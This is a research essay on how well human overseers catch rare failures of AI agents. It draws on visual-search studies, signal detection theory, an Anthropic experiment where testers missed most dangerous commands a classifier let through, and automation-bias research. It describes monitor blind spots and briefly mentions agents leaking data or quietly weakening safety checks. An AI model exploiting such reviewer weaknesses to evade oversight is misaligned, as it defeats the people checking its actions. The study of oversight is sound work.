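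Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to dismiss the loss of ability altogether, though they mention a reanalysis of one large dataset that found evidence of lapses instead. The difference between reluctance and lapses matters for oversight because reluctance mainly affects doubtful cases, while a person who has stopped watching will also miss obvious failures.

### Rare targets in plain view

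*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts a double jump, which is over in an instant, with medical screening, where the image stays up until the expert moves on. One might expect people with unlimited time to find rare things as reliably as common ones.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of inspected cases that contain a target. Their observers looked for tools in cluttered displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs that roughly imitated X-rayed luggage. The observers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and his colleagues suggested that after a long run of correct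 "nothing there" answers, people give up in less time than it takes, on average, to find a target.

Researchers struggle to study targets that appear much less than 1% of the time in a laboratory, because an observer would have to search thousands of displays with no target. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) instead used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for forbidden items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports results from about 200 million trials. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these in only 27% of their appearances. For items that appeared more than 1% of the time, the detection rate was 92%. The relation was close to logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection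 rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

The 27% comes from a game, and players who have hardly ever seen an item may not know what it looks like, so the figure probably reflects unfamiliarity as well as rarity. An overseer of an AI system would face both problems. Mitroff and Biggs also point out that a category can be uncommon while each of its members is far less common. Cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, but one particular sign of it, architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Similarly, a firm might find that 1% of its agents' runs go wrong and still never have seen most of the ways they can fail.

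*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from people doing their real jobs. The researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the additions. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the sitting. All six radiologists in the sitting found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

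As well as differing in prevalence, one setting was a working clinic and the other was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have favoured the clinic, where the radiologists believed that real patients depended on them. That is plausible, though radiologists who know they are being tested may also try harder. A cleaner comparison would require either adding many cancer cases to a real clinic's workload, which the staff would notice at once, or having radiologists read thousands of healthy cases in a laboratory.

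### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Psychologists usually explain these results with signal detection theory. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence that a target is present. This evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless cases and on a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), for targets. The two curves overlap, so some harmless cases look more suspicious than some targets. A larger d′ means less overlap, so d′ measures sensitivity, the observer's ability to tell targets from harmless cases.

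The observer also needs a decision threshold and reports a target whenever the evidence exceeds it. Reporting a real target is a hit, and reporting a harmless case is a false alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. Someone who misses many targets may therefore have poor sensitivity or just a high threshold, and we can't tell which from the miss rate alone.

The best threshold depends on prevalence and on what mistakes cost. Evidence of strength x favours a target over a harmless case by a factor of exp(d′x − d′²/2). Reporting is worthwhile when that factor is larger than the odds against a target, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to a miss. With p for prevalence, solving for x gives the threshold that minimises expected cost:

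d′/2 + ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]/d′

When targets are as common as harmless cases and both mistakes cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two curves. Rarity raises it, and expensive misses lower it. For an observer with d′ = 2, it works out like this over 10,000 cases:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Best threshold | Targets caught | False alarms |
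|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 4,207 of 5,000 (84%) | 793 |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 5 |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1.0 | 84 of 100 (84%) | 1,571 |

The observer in the second row is as perceptive as the one in the first and is making the right choice, given how bad each kind of error is assumed to be. Keeping the old threshold would have caught 74 more targets but caused more than 1,500 extra false alarms. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that trade is worth making, and detection returns to 84%. But then only about one report in 20 is of a real target, and the observer has to keep making such reports all day without starting to distrust them.

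The off-switch example with one bad plan in 1,000 is more extreme, because a miss there does 4,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A reviewer with d′ = 2 who followed the formula would stop 95% of the bad plans but also block 38% of the good ones, and only about one in 400 blocked plans would be bad. Running the system with this review would be worth about 4.4 per plan, which is better than not running it. If the same reviewer were pressured to block no more than 5% of the good plans, they would stop only 64% of the bad ones. That is below the three quarters needed, so the system would do more harm than good.

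Experiments largely support the idea that rarity changes the threshold but not sensitivity. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Observers set much stricter thresholds when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the difference in sensitivity was indistinguishable from zero. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. The researchers also lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

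The model also helps explain a result that seems to contradict the mammography study. In a 2003 laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. But their measure of accuracy combined performance at every possible threshold, so it could stay the same even if the radiologists' own thresholds moved. When they reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence.

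### How far real observers shift

People move their thresholds in the direction the formula gives, but usually not as far. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports one experiment in enough detail to check this. Observers looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. When half of the displays contained a tool, they missed 10% of the tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the displays without one. When only 2% of the displays contained a tool, they missed 31% and raised false alarms on 0.06%. These rates imply a d′ of about 3.7 in both conditions and a rise in the threshold of about 0.8. The formula gives a rise of about 1.0, however serious each kind of mistake is, as long as its seriousness is the same in both conditions. The estimate is rough because the ten observers made only about six false alarms in total when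 tools were rare.

In the mammography study, the readers' threshold shifted far less than the formula implies. They wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the sitting and 20% in the clinic, which puts their thresholds at about 0.6 and 0.8. If a miss had been equally bad, relative to a false alarm, in both settings, the formula would have given a clinical threshold of about 3.2, and the readers would have caught about 8% of the cancers in the clinic. They caught 70%. Presumably they cared more about missing a cancer when they thought a real woman had it. Their clinical threshold would be about right if a miss were 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

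The same rates suggest that readers in the clinic may have been worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, as well as using a stricter threshold. They imply a d′ of about 1.8 in the sitting but only 1.4 in the clinic. This could be chance, since there were 50 cases of each kind and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. But it would fit with mind wandering. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. It attributes most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, and an overseer's threshold is of no use during such lapses.

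### Remedies that ask people to look harder

Slowing people down does not work very well as a remedy for giving up too early. Wolfe and his colleagues tried penalising fast answers and forcing a delay, but the low-prevalence effect persisted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other remedies that had limited success. Using eye trackers to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Filming people improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets. Having two people search the same display helped in one study but not in another. Payment works somewhat better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but prevalence still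 influenced them more than reward did.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often see the rare target but have already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. So they gave a second group of ten people a key for reversing the previous answer. When targets appeared in 50%, 10% and 2% of trials, this group missed 4%, 10% and 10% of them, while the group without the key missed 10%, 19% and 31%. Before the corrections, the two groups had done about equally badly. Misses accounted for 94% of the corrections.

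This result is good evidence that not every miss is a failure to notice. It suggests that an office worker who approves an agent's actions every few seconds should have an undo button, provided that each action can be delayed long enough to undo the approval. But the result depends on how quickly people respond. The observers took less than three seconds per display on average, whereas radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty responses explain misses in radiology. They also doubted that prevalence had much to do with those misses, but the later mammography study is evidence against that second doubt. In 2009, Van Wert and colleagues found that people frequently miss some types of rare target even when they can correct their responses.

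Another remedy removes the threshold. Taylor and colleagues, in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, asked people to pick the item most similar to the target on every trial, whether or not a target was present. Across three experiments with about 40 adults each, the researchers did not detect the low-prevalence effect when people used this strategy. This fits the model, because ranking items requires sensitivity but no decision about how much evidence is enough.

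Someone still has to decide whether the most suspicious item is really a target. An airport cannot open every passenger's bag just because each bag contains one object that looks more like a gun than the others. Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which people said whether the item they had picked really was a target, and Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect came back at that step. A person reading a long record of an agent's work may still do better to start by asking which step looks worst than whether anything is wrong, but their judgment of whether anything is wrong would remain vulnerable to the same effect.

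### Planting failures for people to find

The most promising remedy is to make targets less rare. Wolfe and his colleagues inserted a short burst of trials in which half of the displays contained a target and people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Of the seven changes they tried, only this one improved the detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It also produced more false alarms, as the threshold account predicts.

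Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work when they are scattered through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among misshapen Ls in 250 real displays, 10% of which contained a T. For about half of the students, the experimenters mixed in 50 "probe" displays that always contained a T, and circled it in red after the student answered. The other students got a burst like Wolfe's. Both methods raised detection in the real displays by a similar amount, without a noticeable increase in false alarms.

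In the second experiment, the important one for oversight, 160 students looked for either of two targets, a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and the experimenters varied how many of the planted targets were of each kind. The more often they planted a target, the more the students improved at finding it. Students who saw only planted Ts became better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that students had learned where to look, rather than to search more thoroughly. With planted targets, they looked at about as many items as before, roughly 17 of 24 in a display without a target, but they looked first at items that resembled the target planted most often.

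Planted targets can help even if they are not exact copies of the real ones. Wolfe's observers searched for guns and knives, and improved even though the planted weapons were different examples from the real ones. But an O is a different kind of target from a T. If a company tests its overseers by planting runs in which an agent leaks customer data, they may well get better at spotting leaks, including leaks through unfamiliar routes. Nothing in these experiments suggests that they would also get better at noticing an agent that quietly weakens a safety check.

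Planted tests cannot include failures that nobody anticipated. They could even mislead managers, since a team that catches 95% of planted failures has shown its ability only on failures that someone had already imagined. Airports have the same limitation with Threat Image Projection, a system that adds fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. The system is still useful for checking whether a particular screener is paying attention at all.

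In a fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues found that planting targets works mainly by changing how common people think targets are, rather than through the feedback itself. This helps explain why feedback has inconsistent effects. Mackworth's observers did better when they were told how they were performing, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift towards strict thresholds for reporting a target when targets were rare. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was present, so people learn not to expect one. Kunar and colleagues reversed the effect in a mammography task by exaggerating how many cancers people had missed. Staff would probably discover the exaggeration if an employer used this method for long.

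### From pictures to an agent's actions

Nearly all of this research concerns pictures, while an overseer of an AI agent mostly reads text, such as commands, messages and changes to code. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* comes closer, reporting that people also miss the rarer of two targets more often when they search a continuous stream. Network security analysts may have the most similar job. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, they have to investigate each of a large number of alerts, most of them false. That makes the comparison reasonable, but this description of their work doesn't show how many attacks they miss.

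Deciding whether an agent's action is acceptable is often classification rather than search, and people who classify without feedback sometimes do the opposite of what Wolfe's observers did. Levari and colleagues found that as one category became rarer, people expanded it to include cases they would previously have excluded. Overseers who never learn whether their objections were justified might likewise start objecting to trivial things. They would catch more failures at first, but their colleagues might start to ignore them.

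Caruso and colleagues report that people who get feedback show the usual tendency to miss rare targets in tasks as varied as spotting road hazards, identifying cancerous blood cells and matching unfamiliar faces. The feedback an overseer gets is likely to be skewed toward approval. Approving an action seems correct whenever no harm is visible, even if the overseer missed a failure whose harm is slow or hidden.

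Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Severe weakening of oversight occurred in 1.9% of coding sessions even in the collection where it was most common, and a session can contain a great many actions. Someone who approves them one by one would therefore face a prevalence closer to that of the ultra-rare items in the smartphone game.

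Perhaps the biggest difference is that the observers in these experiments knew what they were looking for: a T, a tool or a tumour. When people search for several things at once, they miss targets they know only as a category, such as "furniture", much more often than particular objects they have memorised. People overseeing an AI have to look for "anything that might lead to a catastrophe", which is an even vaguer category.

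d′ is probably lower when the target is vague, when the overseer only half understands a long technical record, or when the overseer's skill has faded from lack of use. Nobody has measured d′ for unanticipated failures of AI agents, but the plan reviewer example shows how much it matters. If d′ were 1 instead of 2, and one plan in 1,000 were still bad, the best threshold would stop 97% of the bad plans but also block 81% of the good ones. The system would then be worth about 0.7 per plan, less than a tenth of its value with a perfect reviewer.

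## Whether people catch the errors that automated checks miss

The plan reviewer in these calculations worked alone. Companies increasingly also run an automated check on an AI agent's actions, and a person then adds protection only against the failures that the check misses. The share of those failures that the person catches is the residual catch rate, which can be very different from the person's overall accuracy.

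Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 dangerous actions and an automated check stops 900 of them. A reviewer who spots 800 of the 1,000 adds nothing if the check also stopped all 800, while a reviewer who spots only 100 prevents all the remaining harm if those are the 100 that the check missed.

Two checks fail together with probability

P(machine misses) × P(person misses, given that the machine missed).

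The second factor is one minus the residual catch rate. It equals the person's overall miss rate only if the errors are independent, so that a miss by the machine makes a miss by the person neither more nor less likely. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses the overall miss rate when arguing that an imperfect AI assistant can still make a laboratory safer. Radpour calculates that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and the assistant spots 70%, together they will miss 20% × 30% = 6%.

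But the same two rates are compatible with any joint miss rate from 0%, where the researcher catches everything the assistant misses, to 20%, where the assistant misses every hazard the researcher misses and so adds nothing. Radpour recognises that errors become correlated when people defer to an AI system, but expects them to stay largely uncorrelated when the system only advises.

Two checks can also fail together when neither influences the other, because some cases are hard for both. Suppose half of all failures are easy to spot and half are hard, and that a person and a machine each miss 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Each misses 20% overall. Together they miss 7.2%, the average of 0.02² and 0.38², rather than the 4% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. The person catches 80% of all failures but only 64% of those the machine missed.

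### An experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published the most direct measurement so far for AI agents. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment comparing two ways of reviewing the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent used to ask users to approve actions one by one. In the newer "auto mode", an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks the ones it considers risky.

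The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the overlap follows from these numbers:

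| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, a residual catch rate of 5.2%. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). The classifier alone lets 11.0% of dangerous commands through, and a person alone lets 86.4% through. With both, 10.4% get through, only 0.6 percentage points fewer than with the classifier alone.

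With only six catches, the true residual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. If the errors were independent, a result this far below 16 would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That probability would be too low if the study used only a few different commands, because the classifier's misses might then come from just one or two of them.

The testers never saw the classifier's verdicts, so deference to it cannot explain the overlap. Presumably some commands looked harmless to both. The rate could be even lower in practice if people review only the commands the classifier has passed. They would know that a machine had already approved every command, and they would see dangerous ones about a ninth as often, which would worsen the low-prevalence effect.

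People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of this decline may be a selection effect, since people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth. But it also fits the finding by Mackworth and later researchers that people miss more signals the longer they keep watch.

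The 13.6% may not hold for human oversight in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and announced the result along with its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers had no codebase of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier evidently doesn't block everything, since only about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses it, included a block.

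Evidence from ordinary use points in the same direction but is weaker. Among sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

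The experiment's most important limitation for unanticipated events is that it tested recognizable dangers. Anthropic built the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. A classifier might miss every instance of a danger that nobody had thought of, leaving only the person to catch it, and the experiment did not measure how often people would. People approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which gives little reason for optimism, though an unfamiliar action might look strange enough to make someone stop. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on.

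### How seeing the machine's answer changes the person's

In most workplaces, the person sees the machine's conclusion. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A reliable system also encourages complacency, a learned carelessness. Both make people less likely to catch the errors that automated checks miss, because they affect people most when the machine is wrong.

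Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, to test whether they would catch an AI's errors. In the first session they had no AI. In the other three, they saw verdicts that they believed came from an AI program but that the researchers had chosen. Four of the X-rays showed lung cancers that the supposed program called normal. Working alone, the radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers. With the false verdicts, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the results.

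This is a clean comparison because the cancers and the readers stayed the same, but the analysis included only four cancers and five radiologists. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier study by Alberdi and colleagues that found a larger effect in the same direction. When a computer aid missed a cancer on a mammogram, 21% of the readers using the aid reported cancer, compared with 46% of the readers without it.

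Experience helps people catch an AI's errors, but even very experienced people miss many. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from another simulated AI system. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The gap between right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of good suggestions with the harm of bad ones, so it overstates the harm. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

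Laziness is one explanation for missed errors. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort. But people can also miss errors while apparently working hard. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and the others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the task, and then it missed five defects.

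Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those working alone found 4.2. The pictures were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure where they had looked. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush. Cymek and colleagues conclude that students in the robot group probably looked at the boards less attentively. If so, an employer can't detect complacency by checking how long reviewers spend on a case or whether they scroll to the end.

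Help from an AI system can raise people's overall accuracy while making them worse at correcting the system's errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions of the kind that overseers face, such as whether an AI system is being deceptive or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. Without help, the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of all the questions but only 36.7% of those that Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got wrong.

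The researchers then tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. People's overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but their accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell to 20.6%. In the other, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, while accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Judged by overall accuracy alone, the Gemini version would have looked like an improvement.

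People given Sonnet's list of answers could not see which was the model's top choice, so they were not simply following it. Yet on a set of questions about deception, when the top choice was wrong and the list included a correct answer, they chose the correct answer only 11% of the time. Perhaps the rationale for the wrong answer convinced them. The comparisons between conditions are observational, so something other than the assistance may explain some of the differences. Shi and colleagues also chose questions that are difficult for models, so the percentages would not apply to easier work.

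Whether people catch an AI's errors seems to depend partly on what they are shown. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who were checking the factual accuracy of AI outputs with an AI assistant's help. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. An overseer who must judge from the evidence may still be misled if that evidence is poorly selected, but has at least a chance of disagreeing with the assistant's conclusion.

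### When people do catch what the machine missed

Breast cancer screening in Germany is a much more encouraging example. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists and, separately, by AI software. The radiologists saw the software's results only after finishing their own reading. Of the 115 cancers the screening found, the software missed 13, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative, and the radiologists caught all 13.

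They were bound to do so in one sense, because a cancer that everyone missed would not have been counted. The results for a single radiologist are more informative. An average radiologist caught 88 of the 115 cancers, the software caught 102, and the two combined caught 111. The radiologist therefore caught about nine of the 13 that the software missed, a residual catch rate of 69%. If the radiologist's misses were independent of the software's, we would expect about ten. The 69% is still an overestimate if everyone missed some cancers, but it is far above the 5.2% in Anthropic's experiment.

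Reading without seeing the machine's answer probably helped the radiologists, but Anthropic's testers did not see the classifier's output either, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The radiologists were also certified specialists whose task was to look for cancer, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task that each approval prompt interrupted.

Another breast screening study suggests that people do not always defer to machines. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed radiologists the marks of a first reader, which was either another radiologist or an AI system. The second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as one from another radiologist. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew who or what had made the marks, compared with 13.6% when they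 did not.

However, most of this scepticism concerned false alarms. With a false alarm, the second reader can examine the healthy tissue that was marked, but a miss leaves no mark to check. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers confirmed 303 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had marked, but found 20 of the 52 that the first reader had missed, or 38%. Cancer was far more common in Sossavi and colleagues' sample than in real screening, where second readers may catch a smaller share of misses.

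People have an advantage over a second AI model as a backup because their errors are less correlated with the first model's. On Shi and colleagues' questions, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But nobody always knows this, and Shi and colleagues found that using confidence to decide whose answer to use didn't help on average. Across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures, the best rule for each combination did an average of 0.3 percentage points worse than always using the people or always using the model, whichever was better.

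### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

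The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better alone. Combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when the people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both results with AI systems that were right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time.

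Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, human review becomes less useful as AI systems surpass their reviewers, just as the systems' work becomes harder to check. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. But the experiments mostly predate current AI systems, and their results varied widely. Overall accuracy also doesn't reflect how much worse a missed disaster is than a false alarm.

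The loss of 0.54 also doesn't show that adding a human check makes a system more dangerous. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person saw the AI's input before making the final decision, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A reviewer who can add blocks but not lift them can't let through anything the machine would have stopped. That reviewer may still waste time on false alarms, and a company may relax its automated check because a person is there. Claude Code's auto mode only partly works this way, because the agent sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead after a block.

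### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known example used to argue for human judgment is Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov's rejection of a computer's warning of nuclear attack. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites, when an alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Four more warnings followed. According to BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the system rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". Petrov correctly reported to army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

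The satellite's designers had not anticipated the cause. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) conclude in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that sunlight had probably bounced off high clouds above a missile base in Montana and into the satellite's infrared sensors, which registered it as the glow of rocket engines. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to reduce reflected sunlight, but near the autumn equinox that angle happened to line up the sun, the clouds and the satellite.

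Petrov did not outperform the computer at interpreting the satellite's signal. He had other information:

- He knew what an attack should look like. His briefings had described a massive strike, and he reasoned that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", as Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, quotes him.
- Other sensors had detected nothing. Petrov told the BBC that a separate group of radar operators had registered no missiles, and Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, adds that telescopes gave no confirmation.
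- The alert seemed too good. It had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and Petrov was not sure that this was possible in the circumstances.

The lack of radar confirmation may have been weak evidence when Petrov had to decide, although it is often treated as decisive. Ground radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, which gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, while the satellites were supposed to give about 30. For the first 15 minutes after a satellite alert, the radars would therefore have detected nothing even in a real attack. Petrov could use the number of missiles immediately, but reasoning that five were too few for a real attack would also have led him to dismiss a real one that began with five. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

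The popular story also exaggerates how much depended on Petrov. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, told Korducki that alerts went up the chain of command automatically and that Soviet leaders would not have fired before nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. Petrov's judgment was still correct and brave, whether or not it prevented a war.

Still, we can learn little about the residual catch rate from Petrov's case. He overturned a false alarm, as the radiologists often did, and a siren had alerted him when he needed to pay attention. Someone overseeing an AI agent gets no such alert when a classifier lets a dangerous command through. We also can't estimate a rate from one success, especially one that became famous because it was a success. Petrov himself thought his colleagues, who were all professional soldiers without his civilian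 education, would have passed the warning on.

On 9 November 1979, a false warning of a Soviet attack looked exactly like a real one. Someone had accidentally loaded a realistic training tape into the computer that ran the American early-warning programs. Screens at three command centres showed a massive Soviet strike, so Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would not have helped. Officers cancelled the alert within minutes because they checked the raw satellite data and the radars, which did not depend on the faulty display. Forden thinks that if the sunlight in 1983 had produced hundreds of false launches instead of five, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began stationing a satellite over the Atlantic so that it could always see the American missile fields from a second angle.

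## Whether testing or the AI itself can warn of the unanticipated

Petrov's siren was a false alarm, but it got his attention. People who oversee AI agents would miss less if something pointed them to the cases worth examining. Developers could look for such warnings in pre-release tests or build systems that ask for help when a case is beyond them.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company runs an agent on 10,000 test tasks and sees no failures. If the agent fails each task independently with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For n tasks, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For this agent, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%.

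If customers run the agent a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs, and would therefore fail about 100 times a day, still has a 37% chance of completing a 10,000-run test without a failure.

The number of clean runs needed depends on how much harm a failure would do. In the plan reviewer example, a good plan gained 10 and a bad one lost 40,000. Running without review is worthwhile only if fewer than about one plan in 4,000 is bad, and it takes about 12,000 clean runs to show this. If a bad plan lost 40 million, it would take about 12 million clean runs.

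*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars do sometimes kill people, researchers have to estimate the death rate, and getting within 20% of it takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet, and measuring the rate for safer cars would take even longer.

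Driverless cars have now travelled about that minimum distance. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis in several American cities had covered over 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than people in ordinary service. But Waymo had to put the cars into service to collect it, so the public bore the risk that the test was supposed to measure. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

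Kalra and Paddock treat miles driven as the only evidence that an autonomous vehicle is safe. A reliability researcher who replied to them in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thinks this is unrealistic, because nobody would develop a car without other reasons to believe it was safe. He asks how much the driving adds to those reasons, and finds that confidence after testing depends heavily on confidence before it. For example, suppose engineers think an agent either never fails or fails once in 10,000 runs. If they start out 90% sure it never fails, 10,000 clean runs reduce the probability of a fault from 10% to about 4%. If they start at 50-50, the same runs reduce it only to 27%, and they would need another 22,000 clean runs to reach 4%.

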